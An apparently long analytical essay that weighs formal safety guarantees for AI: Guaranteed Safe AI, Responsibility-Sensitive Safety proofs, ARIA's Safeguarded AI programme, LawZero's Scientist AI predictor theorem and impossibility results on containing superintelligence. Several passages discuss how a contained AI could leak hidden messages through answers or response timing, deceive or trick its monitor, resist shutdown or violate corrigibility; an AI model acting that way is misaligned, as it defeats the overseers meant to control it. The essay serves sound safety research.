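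Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what is provably impossible". But a proof of impossibility applies only to a mathematical model of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware too, which requires a model of every physical attack that matters.

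### Three components, graded

The 2024 definition sets three conditions. The specification should express how much risk society accepts. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, so a system whose model leaves out a relevant danger does not count as guaranteed safe. This makes the name accurate, but the definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a system for a task as broad as running a household robot, one of the paper's examples.

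The paper grades each component separately:

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: causal models fully audited by human experts | None needed; the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
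| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But their definition also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", which could come from a verifier at level 6 and ensures nothing at any finite time. The word "guaranteed" alone therefore doesn't show which kind of guarantee a system has.

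The footnote with (1 − ε)ⁿ shows how an imperfect world model weakens the guarantee from a perfect proof. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second, and the chance that its world model goes wrong at any step, given that it has been right so far, is one in a million. The proven property then holds for an hour with a probability of at least 96%, but for a full day with a probability of at least only 42%. The proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from observations, much as they would a failure rate.

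### Keeping a safe distance

Self-driving cars are a good example because part of the problem has a real theorem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the company Mobileye. They argued that test driving alone cannot establish the safety they wanted, because to show that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles and start again whenever it changed the planning software. This is a strong argument for proof, and it is easy to underestimate. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without an intervention, yet Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that after such a test the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million.

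Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the simplest rule as a theorem about two cars in one lane. When the car in front brakes, the car behind takes up to ρ seconds to respond and then brakes at a comfortable rate. It will not hit the car in front if the gap at the start is positive and larger than

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

where v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its comfortable braking rate, and B is the hardest the front car can brake. The proof has three steps:

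1. Assume the worst. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it responds, and the front car brakes as hard as it can throughout.
2. Since B is larger than b, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so only those two moments need checking.
3. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers. If the gap is larger than the difference, the rear car stops in time.

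Hasuo quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. For two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the formula gives the first row of this table. The other rows change one assumption at a time:

| Situation | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 69.9 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 102.8 m |
| The rear car's brakes manage only 3 m/s² | 108.9 m |
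| The front car stops dead | 126.1 m |

Suppose our car keeps a gap of 70 metres because its world model sets its braking at 4 m/s², but worn pads reduce it to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car hits the stopped car at about 15 metres per second. The proof is still valid and would pass a proof checker.

Hasuo deliberately leaves out the last row, giving the example of a car that a comet suddenly stops. A car that hits a stationary lorry also stops almost instantly, and this is more common. Hasuo also ignores the lengths of the cars, so an engineer has to measure the gap from bumper to bumper.

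The guarantee also depends on what the specification requires. No one can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision, because a car boxed in by others cannot stop them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. They leave the parameter values to discussions with regulators. A car could meet this specification and its passenger could still die in a crash that was someone else's fault. This may be the best specification available, but "provably safe" describes it poorly from the passenger's point of view.

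The theorem can still help when a neural network that nobody can verify drives the car. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a monitor that lets an untrusted controller drive while the distance rule holds, and otherwise switches to a simple controller that brakes. Because the theorem covers only braking that begins while the gap is large enough, the monitor must predict the gap slightly ahead of time and switch before it becomes too small. Engineers then need to trust only the monitor, the brakes and the sensors, which is much easier than verifying the network.

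### What the critics said, and the reply

Nora Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 paper, collected the main objections and answered them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Many came from Andrew Dickson, whose main objection is that proofs apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, engineers proved that the landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover would run as designed, but not that the rover would land.

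Ammann agrees that guarantees are about models but replies that a model need only be sound, not exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 for a temperature is sound if the temperature stays below 50. This also answers Dickson's objection that a proof would need very detailed data about the starting conditions. The distance rule, for example, needs only two positions and two speeds.

But no proof can establish that reality stays within the model's limits, and wider limits make the system less useful. A car that allows for the vehicle ahead stopping instantly needs a gap of 126 metres, and on a busy motorway other drivers will keep moving into it. Ammann's example of a good abstraction is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but Ammann notes that the abstraction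 has no certified error bound. The example shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that anyone can build a sound one for a complicated setting.

Ammann's second line of defence is a runtime monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a backup when they differ. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom the 2024 paper thanks for contributions, supports monitoring but commented that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". I think this goes too far. If the guarantee is conditional, it makes sense to check its conditions, as a car can do by testing its own brakes. But the monitor has to notice the problem early enough. If the vehicle 70 metres ahead stops instantly, our car will hit it at about 21 metres per second even if the monitor works perfectly.

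Dickson also accused advocates of promising failure rates of zero. Ammann answered that a proof can instead set an upper bound on the probability of failure, such as a 1% chance of overheating. This is a fair defence of the 2024 paper, which allows for probabilistic bounds, but a weaker defence of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about what is "provably impossible". One commenter who works on the approach thought "guaranteed" was a misnomer if the method is meant to be one imperfect layer of protection among several.

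Ammann answers the objection that guarantees may last only a short time by arguing that short guarantees can be enough. The verifier need only show that, for the next two steps, say, the backup controller could still bring the system to safety. This works well for a car, which can brake, but not for a laboratory that has released a virus, because no backup controller can retrieve the virus.

A clever AI could also hide harmful messages in its answers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can communicate at most one bit per question, by answering or refusing. The AI could still leak a thousand bits over a thousand questions, and more through the time it takes to answer. Most useful tasks also have many correct answers, such as writing a program to sort a list. When uniqueness is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting the AI's freedom of choice,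 which weakens the protection but makes it usable for more tasks.

### Four versions of a safe DNA synthesiser

A recurring example is a machine that makes DNA to order and must never make anything dangerous. Over two years, the advocates described four different guarantees:

- In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans".
- In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described an AI that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.
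- Ammann's reply proposes checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, by comparing each one with every protein on the cell's surface.
- Omohundro, commenting on that reply, described a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by people such as a biosafety board, and a machine that provably makes nothing else.

Dickson objected that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann avoids this by asking a narrower question, and accepts that this version would also block some useful gene therapies. The narrower question does not cover sequences that code for toxins, which can harm people without entering their cells as a virus does. Omohundro's version is the easiest to prove because its theorem is only about whether the machine follows the list, and the board has to answer the hard biological question.

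Omohundro also wrote that "we certainly weren't proposing some kind of automatic system" to decide which sequences are safe, though the 2023 paper is hard to read as proposing anything else. The new proposal is better, but it should have been presented as a correction to the earlier claim.

### Narrow when feasible, general when important

Hatfield-Dodds's most damaging objection is that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the need for rigorous guarantees for powerful AI in general when arguing that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds adds that different people often make the two arguments, and calls the programme "vaporware".

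Ammann acknowledges that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Yet it is meant for AI that may be able to exploit human psychology, copy itself to other computers or improve itself. These positions are compatible if people contain such an AI and use it only for tasks where a verifier can check its answers. Ammann describes the proposal this way, as a containment system.

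That answers the charge of inconsistency but makes the result less important, because containing one AI does not protect anyone from a similar AI that somebody else runs without a verifier. Tegmark and Omohundro saw this problem and proposed that all powerful hardware run only proven code, so their solution needs a worldwide agreement as well as a proof. Ammann's other answer is that many narrow applications could together make society much harder to attack, especially through better software security. Another commenter agreed that this would be valuable but said it is "not really an AI safety agenda", and others replied that security matters to AI safety because thieves could steal a powerful model. The replies seem right to me, though secure software is a much smaller promise than controllable AGI.

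Omohundro kept the stronger claim in his comment for a general online audience, writing that a complex system without a formal proof of safety "is very likely to be unsafe" and that any approach effective against powerful AI must use formal methods. No theorem supports either statement. The completeness theorem concerns whether a proof exists, and most systems lack a written proof because nobody has tried to write one.

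### Cheaper proofs

One of the advocates' forecasts, that AI would get much better at proving theorems, has held up well. Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discover an algorithm, write the specification, write code that meets it, and prove that the code does. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hardest and expected AI to take them over. They cited automated provers, which had gone from proving 56.5% of the theorems in the MetaMath library in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. Ammann later reported that the best score on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics.

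Language models are also getting better at proving software correct. In 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, published a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for "vericoding", in which a language model receives a formal specification and writes both the code and a proof that the code meets it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. On a separate test of proving existing Dafny code correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results predate today's models.

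In all these tests, somebody else supplies the specification. Suppose it requires only that a sorting program's output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification for every input, and an AI could easily prove it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Any competent programmer will notice that omission, but an omission in a specification for "the power grid remains safe" may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

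Dickson had predicted this difficulty, arguing that AI would help with proofs but that many of the greatest challenges lay in modelling and specification. Ammann replied that AI assistants could help with those too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding surprising cases for human experts to judge. That is plausible, and AI is good at finding counterexamples such as the empty list. But a person still has to recognise that the counterexample is bad, and a proof checker cannot certify that no others remain.

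### ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann now directs it. It has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. An earlier plan, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning. Other teams would use the resulting "gatekeeper AI" in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA wrote that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain".

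ARIA changed the plan before that happened. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably supply the needed abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition and moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control.

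Dalrymple also argued that a proof checker gives AI models feedback that is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. This is correct for a model that cheats by memorising the test cases, but a proof checker would still accept the empty-list program, which meets its specification in all cases.

The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), also revised the political aim. The original aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this "less likely" and emphasises making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also concedes much of Dickson's point about specifications, writing that as proving becomes easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme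 now aims to help people write and audit specifications.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal methods have a track record there. In HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Those proofs took a great deal of human labour, which AI can now reduce.

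ARIA's listed projects include theoretical work on subjects such as probability and specification languages, some of it finished. Funding for cybersecurity applications is still open, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. In the May thesis, verified applications on consequential systems were still a goal. A firewall that survives attack by the best available AI models would be impressive evidence for verified software, and engineers could build it without first defining harm to a human being.

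## LawZero's honest predictor, from theorem to interview

Guaranteed safe AI needs a formal definition of harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that writing one is "essentially impossible" where people and society are involved. His non-profit, LawZero, wants to train an AI that only makes predictions. A separate program would send it a plain-English question about how likely an action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

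Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed this design under the name Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published the safety theorem on 30 June 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. By then, Bengio had been making a safety case for the design in public for almost nine months.

### Facts and communication acts

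The core of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It is trained to match a Bayesian posterior, which is defined by giving every possible explanation of the world a prior probability, with more weight on shorter ones, and updating those probabilities on a fixed dataset.

Most of the data is text people wrote, which may be false. Before training, a program would therefore label most sentences as "communication acts", records that a particular source said something at a particular time. It would state only measurements, program outputs and proofs as plain facts. For instance, the Predictor would learn that the Flat Earth Society says the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, without learning that claim as fact.

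Training also makes the Predictor estimate the probability that each claim in the data is true, as part of explaining why somebody made it. When users later ask a question in the factual wording, the answer should be an estimate of what is true, whereas an ordinary language model might imitate what a person would say.

Few verified facts exist about psychology or politics, so the Predictor has to generalize the factual wording from mathematics and science to those subjects. Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption. They also specify what the labelling must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

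Before releasing an answer, a "guardrail" uses the same Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a chosen harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase exceeds a limit, the guardrail withholds the answer.

### Consequence-invariance

Training may penalise the Predictor for inaccuracy, but it may not favour one Predictor over another because of what its answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between versions by how they performed after release. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break the rule. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, compares the intended result to gravity, which pulls down an apple no matter who is sleeping underneath.

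The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. If we swap future events with equal prior probability and leave the past unchanged, training should treat the swapped Predictor exactly as it treated the original.

In a simple example, a marker on a number line moves one step up or down at a time. The chance of a step up is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. A Predictor could steer the marker towards 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. An invariant Predictor can't do this. If it announces 3/4 at position 5, it must announce 1/4 at −5 because the line is mirror-symmetric, and that pushes the marker away from 10. But it can steer the marker towards 0, because announcing 1/4 at 5 and 3/4 at −5 respects the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

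They prove that the exact posterior is invariant in this sense. A partly trained Predictor almost certainly isn't, so they require invariance only of the training process, and they acknowledge that this is hard to certify from the Predictor's behaviour.

### The main theorem

A Predictor is "dangerous" if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit. The theorem sorts Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. It then uses two numbers:

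- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random;
- C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. This is because the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too.

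If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which no probability can exceed. The theorem requires only that C be finite and that the set of Predictors training can reach meet a technical condition. The same inequality would therefore hold, with a much larger C, for a system trained by reinforcement learning to deceive people.

The proof does not use consequence-invariance, which is LawZero's reason for expecting C to be small. LawZero acknowledges this and describes the theorem as "algebraic" once the condition on C is granted.

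Two other results describe what happens as computing power grows without bound. The first is that the Predictor's confident answers become vanishingly rare on questions where the posterior would not be confident. This result assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, which is nearly the same as the conclusion. The second is that the guarded system becomes safe in the limit, if the guardrail would be adequate when run on the exact posterior.

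### How rare are dangerous Predictors?

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot through 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence.

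The assumption that errors are independent fits a neural network poorly, because all its answers come from the same weights. Suppose one Predictor in a million fails to recognize the harm that flattery can do. That fault could produce all 10,000 errors, in which case R would be at least one in a million.

An untrained network that answers 0.5 to every question poses an even simpler problem. It predicts the same probability of harm whether the guardrail releases a reply or withholds it, so the guardrail, as defined, blocks nothing. If the chatbot is harmful, this Predictor is dangerous, and networks like it may be common before training. The paper suggests that starting near 0.5 helps, because missing a harm requires a low estimate. That is true if the guardrail uses a fixed cut-off for the probability of harm, but not if it compares releasing a reply with withholding it. Adding a fixed cut-off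 would fix this case.

The claim that dangerous Predictors are *exponentially* rare comes from an appendix, where Bengio and colleagues assume it. They prove it for a special case in which a Predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 10,000 are critical for safety. On average, 1% of a Predictor's squared error falls on the critical questions. If a Predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 2%, at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ of Predictors are dangerous. But if the critical questions are harder, so that 2% is typical, dangerous Predictors are not rare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent "can collapse" if errors line up unfavourably.

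Even if R is tiny, C matters as much, because accurate forecasters are also astronomically rare among random networks and training still produces them. The loss bands allow for this by comparing only Predictors with similar losses, but training could still accidentally favour the dangerous ones within a band. For example, a shortcut that improves most predictions might also hide one kind of harm.

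Krakovna and Kramar's power-seeking theorem has a similar weakness. They count the goals that fit an agent's training and conclude that most would lead it to avoid shutdown. Bengio and colleagues count predictors instead and conclude that few are dangerous. Neither count establishes which goals or predictors training will select. Bengio and colleagues' argument does have an advantage, because consequence-invariance removes one obvious reason for training to select deception.

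### Self-fulfilling forecasts and hidden knowledge

Bengio and colleagues answer two well-known objections to AI systems that only predict. One is that a prediction can change the outcome. On 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of an election in which people trust the AI so much that they vote for whichever candidate it predicts will win, so either forecast would be correct.

They propose asking the Predictor what would happen after each possible announcement, a question with only one right answer. A separate program then chooses among the forecasts that would come true if announced, using explicit rules that people can audit. This keeps the choice out of the network's weights, where nobody could see it. But in the election example, the program still chooses the winner when it chooses the forecast, even though people can audit the rule it uses.

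The other objection is that a model may represent the truth internally but report something else, which is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bengio and colleagues reply that their Predictor has to reason through statements in ordinary language, which people can read and query. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because the network might hold information that it never states. They argue that full safety does not depend on solving the rest, since hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only through hidden agency that shows up in the Predictor's explanations or through a coordinated pattern of errors, which the main theorem covers. For coordinated errors, their argument is only as strong as the case that C and R are small.

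### What the authors leave out

The paper has an unusually clear statement of its scope. The authors say that they establish a mathematical framework for predictions about statements in ordinary language, a formal account of consequence-invariance, an argument for accuracy and the bound on dangerous Predictors. They reserve the words "theorem" and "proposition" for deductions, and use "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for the rest. They say that they do not cover:

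- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- deliberate misuse;
- whether the posterior itself recognises the relevant hazards;
- a prior or dataset that somebody has rigged;
- adversarial questions, including instructions hidden in text;
- agents built on top of the Predictor;
- several Predictors interacting;
- the unsolved part of ELK;
- corrections to the accuracy results for finite data and computing power.

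The theorem uses the posterior to classify Predictors as dangerous, so it is especially important whether the posterior captures hazards. If nothing in the dataset suggests that a new chemical is toxic, a perfect Predictor might approve its release and still count as safe under the theorem.

### From the talks to the press release

Bengio was making the case for safety well before the paper appeared. His slides, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (2025), date from 2 October 2025. The research organisation FAR.AI then published a summary of another talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025). In January, Fortune ran an interview by Goldman (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*. The 80,000 Hours interview was online by 8 May. LawZero published a press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*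 (2026), two days after the paper.

| Date | Statement | Conditions it mentions | How it treats "guarantee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | Summary of Bengio's talk | Trust applies when the system is highly confident; ELK only partly solved | "sufficient guarantees for safety" |
| 15 January 2026 | Goldman's interview | None of the theorem's assumptions | Does not use the word |
| By 8 May 2026 | 80,000 Hours interview | Training from scratch, with no signal about consequences; misuse excluded | "not 100%", but failure "astronomically unlikely" |
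| 30 June 2026 | Abstract by Bengio and colleagues | Assumptions about training and about rarity | Limited to dangers arising within the Predictor |
| 2 July 2026 | LawZero's press release | "clearly stated conditions", not listed; most of the main exclusions | "not an absolute guarantee" |

The FAR.AI summary says the system "won't lie", but the paper supports a weaker claim. It defines honesty as having no strategic aim and proves only that unjustified confidence becomes rare as computing power grows. A particular trained Predictor could still be confidently wrong.

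Fortune's headline presented a forecast as an achievement. Bengio said he was "very confident that it is possible" to build AI without hidden goals, and that this could take "a reasonable number of years". Goldman also reported that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risk share Bengio's optimism. Readers could not check the claim, because the theorem did not appear until five months later.

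On 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that he had not yet "put out the math". He was careful about several limits. He volunteered, for example, that fine-tuning an existing model would lose the mathematical guarantee, which matters because LawZero's first guardrail may be a fine-tuned model. In other places he went further than the paper would:

- He said that the same kind of mathematics gives agents the same guarantees. The paper leaves agents to future work.
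- He said that adding noise to training helps to secure the guarantees. The paper says that noise "may" help and that its effect still needs study.
- He said that the system protects against anything a randomly initialised network could not do. This describes R but leaves out C, the effect of training.

The abstract is better because it names both main assumptions and describes the rarity of dangerous Predictors as "argued". Its claim to "prove" that the risk is small is still too strong, because the proof shows only that the risk is small if C × R is small. The abstract also omits that the posterior determines what counts as harm.

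LawZero's press release repeats most of the paper's exclusions, including misuse, honest mistakes and larger agentic systems. But it says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", which the paper does not show. The guardrail makes the system safer by withholding answers, so a stricter limit makes it less useful even if every answer is accurate. In the May interview, Bengio had said only that he did not think there was a trade-off between capability and safety, "but we have to build it". The release also quotes a LawZero director calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. A frontier system might try to trick its monitor, and the theorem does not cover adversarial questions.

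### Criticism and tests

In a post about the interview, Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours, summarised two criticisms: that the approach would be less technically solid in practice, and that it might arrive too late because frontier AI is advancing so quickly. Bengio replied to the second that LawZero would start with a guardrail that companies could add to their existing monitors, leaving more time to develop the more ambitious versions. He also argued that relying on current safety methods alone would be foolish when the stakes are so high, which is a good reason to fund the research but not evidence that C and R are small.

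Wiblin asked in the interview whether a model that learns the factual wording from mathematics and science would generalise to subjects such as psychology. He could imagine it working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio answered that the model would fail by being unsure, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1, and that the guardrail would then probably reject the request. The exact posterior should behave this way, but a neural network can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar questions. Bengio also complained that current models are often overconfident.

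In the experiments he described, LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare their honesty and capability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune larger models and check whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues. Early work had already run into a problem with fine-tuning. Even a little, on any data, made most of the open models do worse on standard capability tests, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests.

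Good results would support the design but would not establish the tiny probabilities in the theorem, because a danger that affects one training run in a million is unlikely to appear in a few dozen runs. In an experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page, existing language models could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. This may help show whether a model can tell that it is in training, but it does not measure C or R.

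Bengio and colleagues propose more direct tests. Researchers could train many networks from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. To investigate C, they could check whether information available during training, such as the gradients that adjust the weights, predicts which of those networks are dangerous. If it does, training could be favouring them by accident.

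## Impossibility theorems and "AI cannot be controlled"

LawZero's theorem gives a guarantee under certain conditions, but other theorems rule guarantees out. Most of these build on Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no single program answers it correctly in every case.

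### From halting to harm

In modern terms, the proof has three steps:

1. Suppose somebody has a program, Halts, that always answers correctly.
2. Write a second program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and asks Halts whether that program would stop if run on its own text. Contrary then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no.
3. Run Contrary on its own text. If Halts predicts that it will stop, it loops, and if Halts predicts that it will loop, it stops. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

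*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) extends this result to harm. Its program HaltHarm runs any program T on an input I in isolation and then does something harmful, so it does harm exactly when T stops. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it will ever do harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

Suppose T searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. Nobody could have been sure that HaltHarm was harmless when given this T until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Particular cases can be settled this way, but no single method settles every case.

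Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that never produces any output lacks the property, and program A has it. Write a program that first runs T on I and then behaves like A. This program has the property exactly when T stops, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works for its opposite.)

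Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a program's input-output behaviour. It doesn't cover whether a program has more than 1,000 lines, which anyone can find out by counting. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this restriction when they state the theorem, and they give "display superintelligence" as an example of a property it covers. Fox (2024) answers in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. For example, two programs might output the same insulin dose, one after a second and the other after a year, with very different effects on the patient.

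The HaltHarm argument works for any definition of harm that includes finishing a calculation and then causing damage, and it doesn't need Rice's theorem. Other traits, such as being intelligent or moral, would need their own proofs.

### Every program, or this one

For every checker, there is a program that it misjudges or never finishes judging, but this does not mean that no checker can judge some particular program correctly. For any given program, either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is right. Neither checker gives people a reason to trust its answer, so they still need a proof about that program.

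A program can be harmless even if the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms and does harm only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but Gödel showed that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove the program harmless either.

Small changes to the question can make it decidable:

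| Question about any program on a given input | Can one checker always answer correctly? |
|---|---|
| Will it ever do harm? | No |
| Will it do harm in its first million steps? | Yes, by simulating those steps |
| Will it ever do harm, if it has fixed memory and receives no further input? | Yes in principle, because it must stop or repeat an earlier state |
| Is there a proof of its harmlessness under a million symbols long? | Yes in principle, by searching |

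Real computers have fixed memory, so for them the obstacle is cost. One kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that checking an alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program, but only NP-hard for feedforward neural networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers. NP-hardness can make verification very slow, as it did for the Reluplex verifier, but it does not rule out certificates for individual networks.

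### The containment paper and its headlines

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine "containable" if a control strategy can stop it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and let it act otherwise. A strategy fails this definition if it blocks everything or blocks the machine whenever harm is uncertain. They prove that no filter for arbitrary programs can catch every danger without false alarms, but their title suggests that the machine would get out.

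"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" applies its theorem to superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate every other program and that its programming language includes a harmful instruction. These assumptions aren't quite enough, because a machine could simulate any program it received, print the result and never use the harmful instruction. That machine would be harmless on every input, in the paper's sense of harm, and the proof would be short. The conclusion requires a machine that acts on what it simulates, as HaltHarm does.

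The abstract also states that strict containment "requires simulations" of the machine's program. The paper argues that a checker must not hurt anyone, so it has to run the program in isolation. But a checker can also reason about code without running it, as in a proof by invariant.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss formal verification, but they say that restricting the class of programs "cannot be useful" for superintelligence. They argue that such machines will use Turing-complete languages, which can express any program, and will take the state of the world as input. The first reason is weak, because engineers verified the seL4 microkernel, which is written mostly in C, a Turing-complete language. The second is stronger, because a proof about harm needs a model of the machine's surroundings, and nobody has a complete one.

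Their own illustration, the "busy beaver", has since become a good example of what can be proved about a restricted class of machines. A busy beaver is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no program can identify it for every size. In 2016, about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, using several methods that each handled some of the machines.

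The paper appeared in a journal in January 2021. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where two of the authors then worked, announced that people would not be able to control superintelligent machines. This claim is much broader than the theorem, which does not cover training a machine to be safe, limiting its powers or blocking it by default. ScienceAlert's headline credited the finding to "calculations", although the proof is a short argument by contradiction. IEEE Spectrum wrote more cautiously that a superintelligent AI may be impossible to control.

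In the announcement, co-author Iyad Rahwan said that a containment algorithm might never finish, so people could not tell whether it was still analysing the threat. A deadline would solve that problem, because the operator could refuse to run any program the algorithm had not approved within, for example, an hour.

### Nayebi's finite horizon

The corrigibility theorems in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* assume that an agent keeps the values its designer gave it. Nayebi also considers an agent that hackers have altered. Such an agent might idle while it simulates a program, then do something forbidden if the program stops. No checker can decide for every program whether it will stop, so none can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The July 2025 abstract reports this result accurately and includes the qualifiers "arbitrary"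 and "ever".

Nayebi adds that the limit remains if both the checker and the agents can consult the records of an oversight method, such as a debate between AI systems. (The July version also misclassifies how hard this problem is, because the formula in its proof describes agents that never misbehave, while the stated result is about those that do. The undecidability result does not depend on this.)

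Nayebi then limits the question to a fixed number of steps and calls the result a "decidable island". An agent counts as safe if its probability of a violation within those steps is exactly 0. Nayebi states in the July version that a verifier can decide this in randomised polynomial time, meaning quickly and with a small chance of error. The verifier in the proof simulates the agent repeatedly, with some noise added for privacy, and outputs "safe" if the estimated failure rate is below 1/4. An agent that fails one time in five would usually pass, and more samples would make it more likely to pass.

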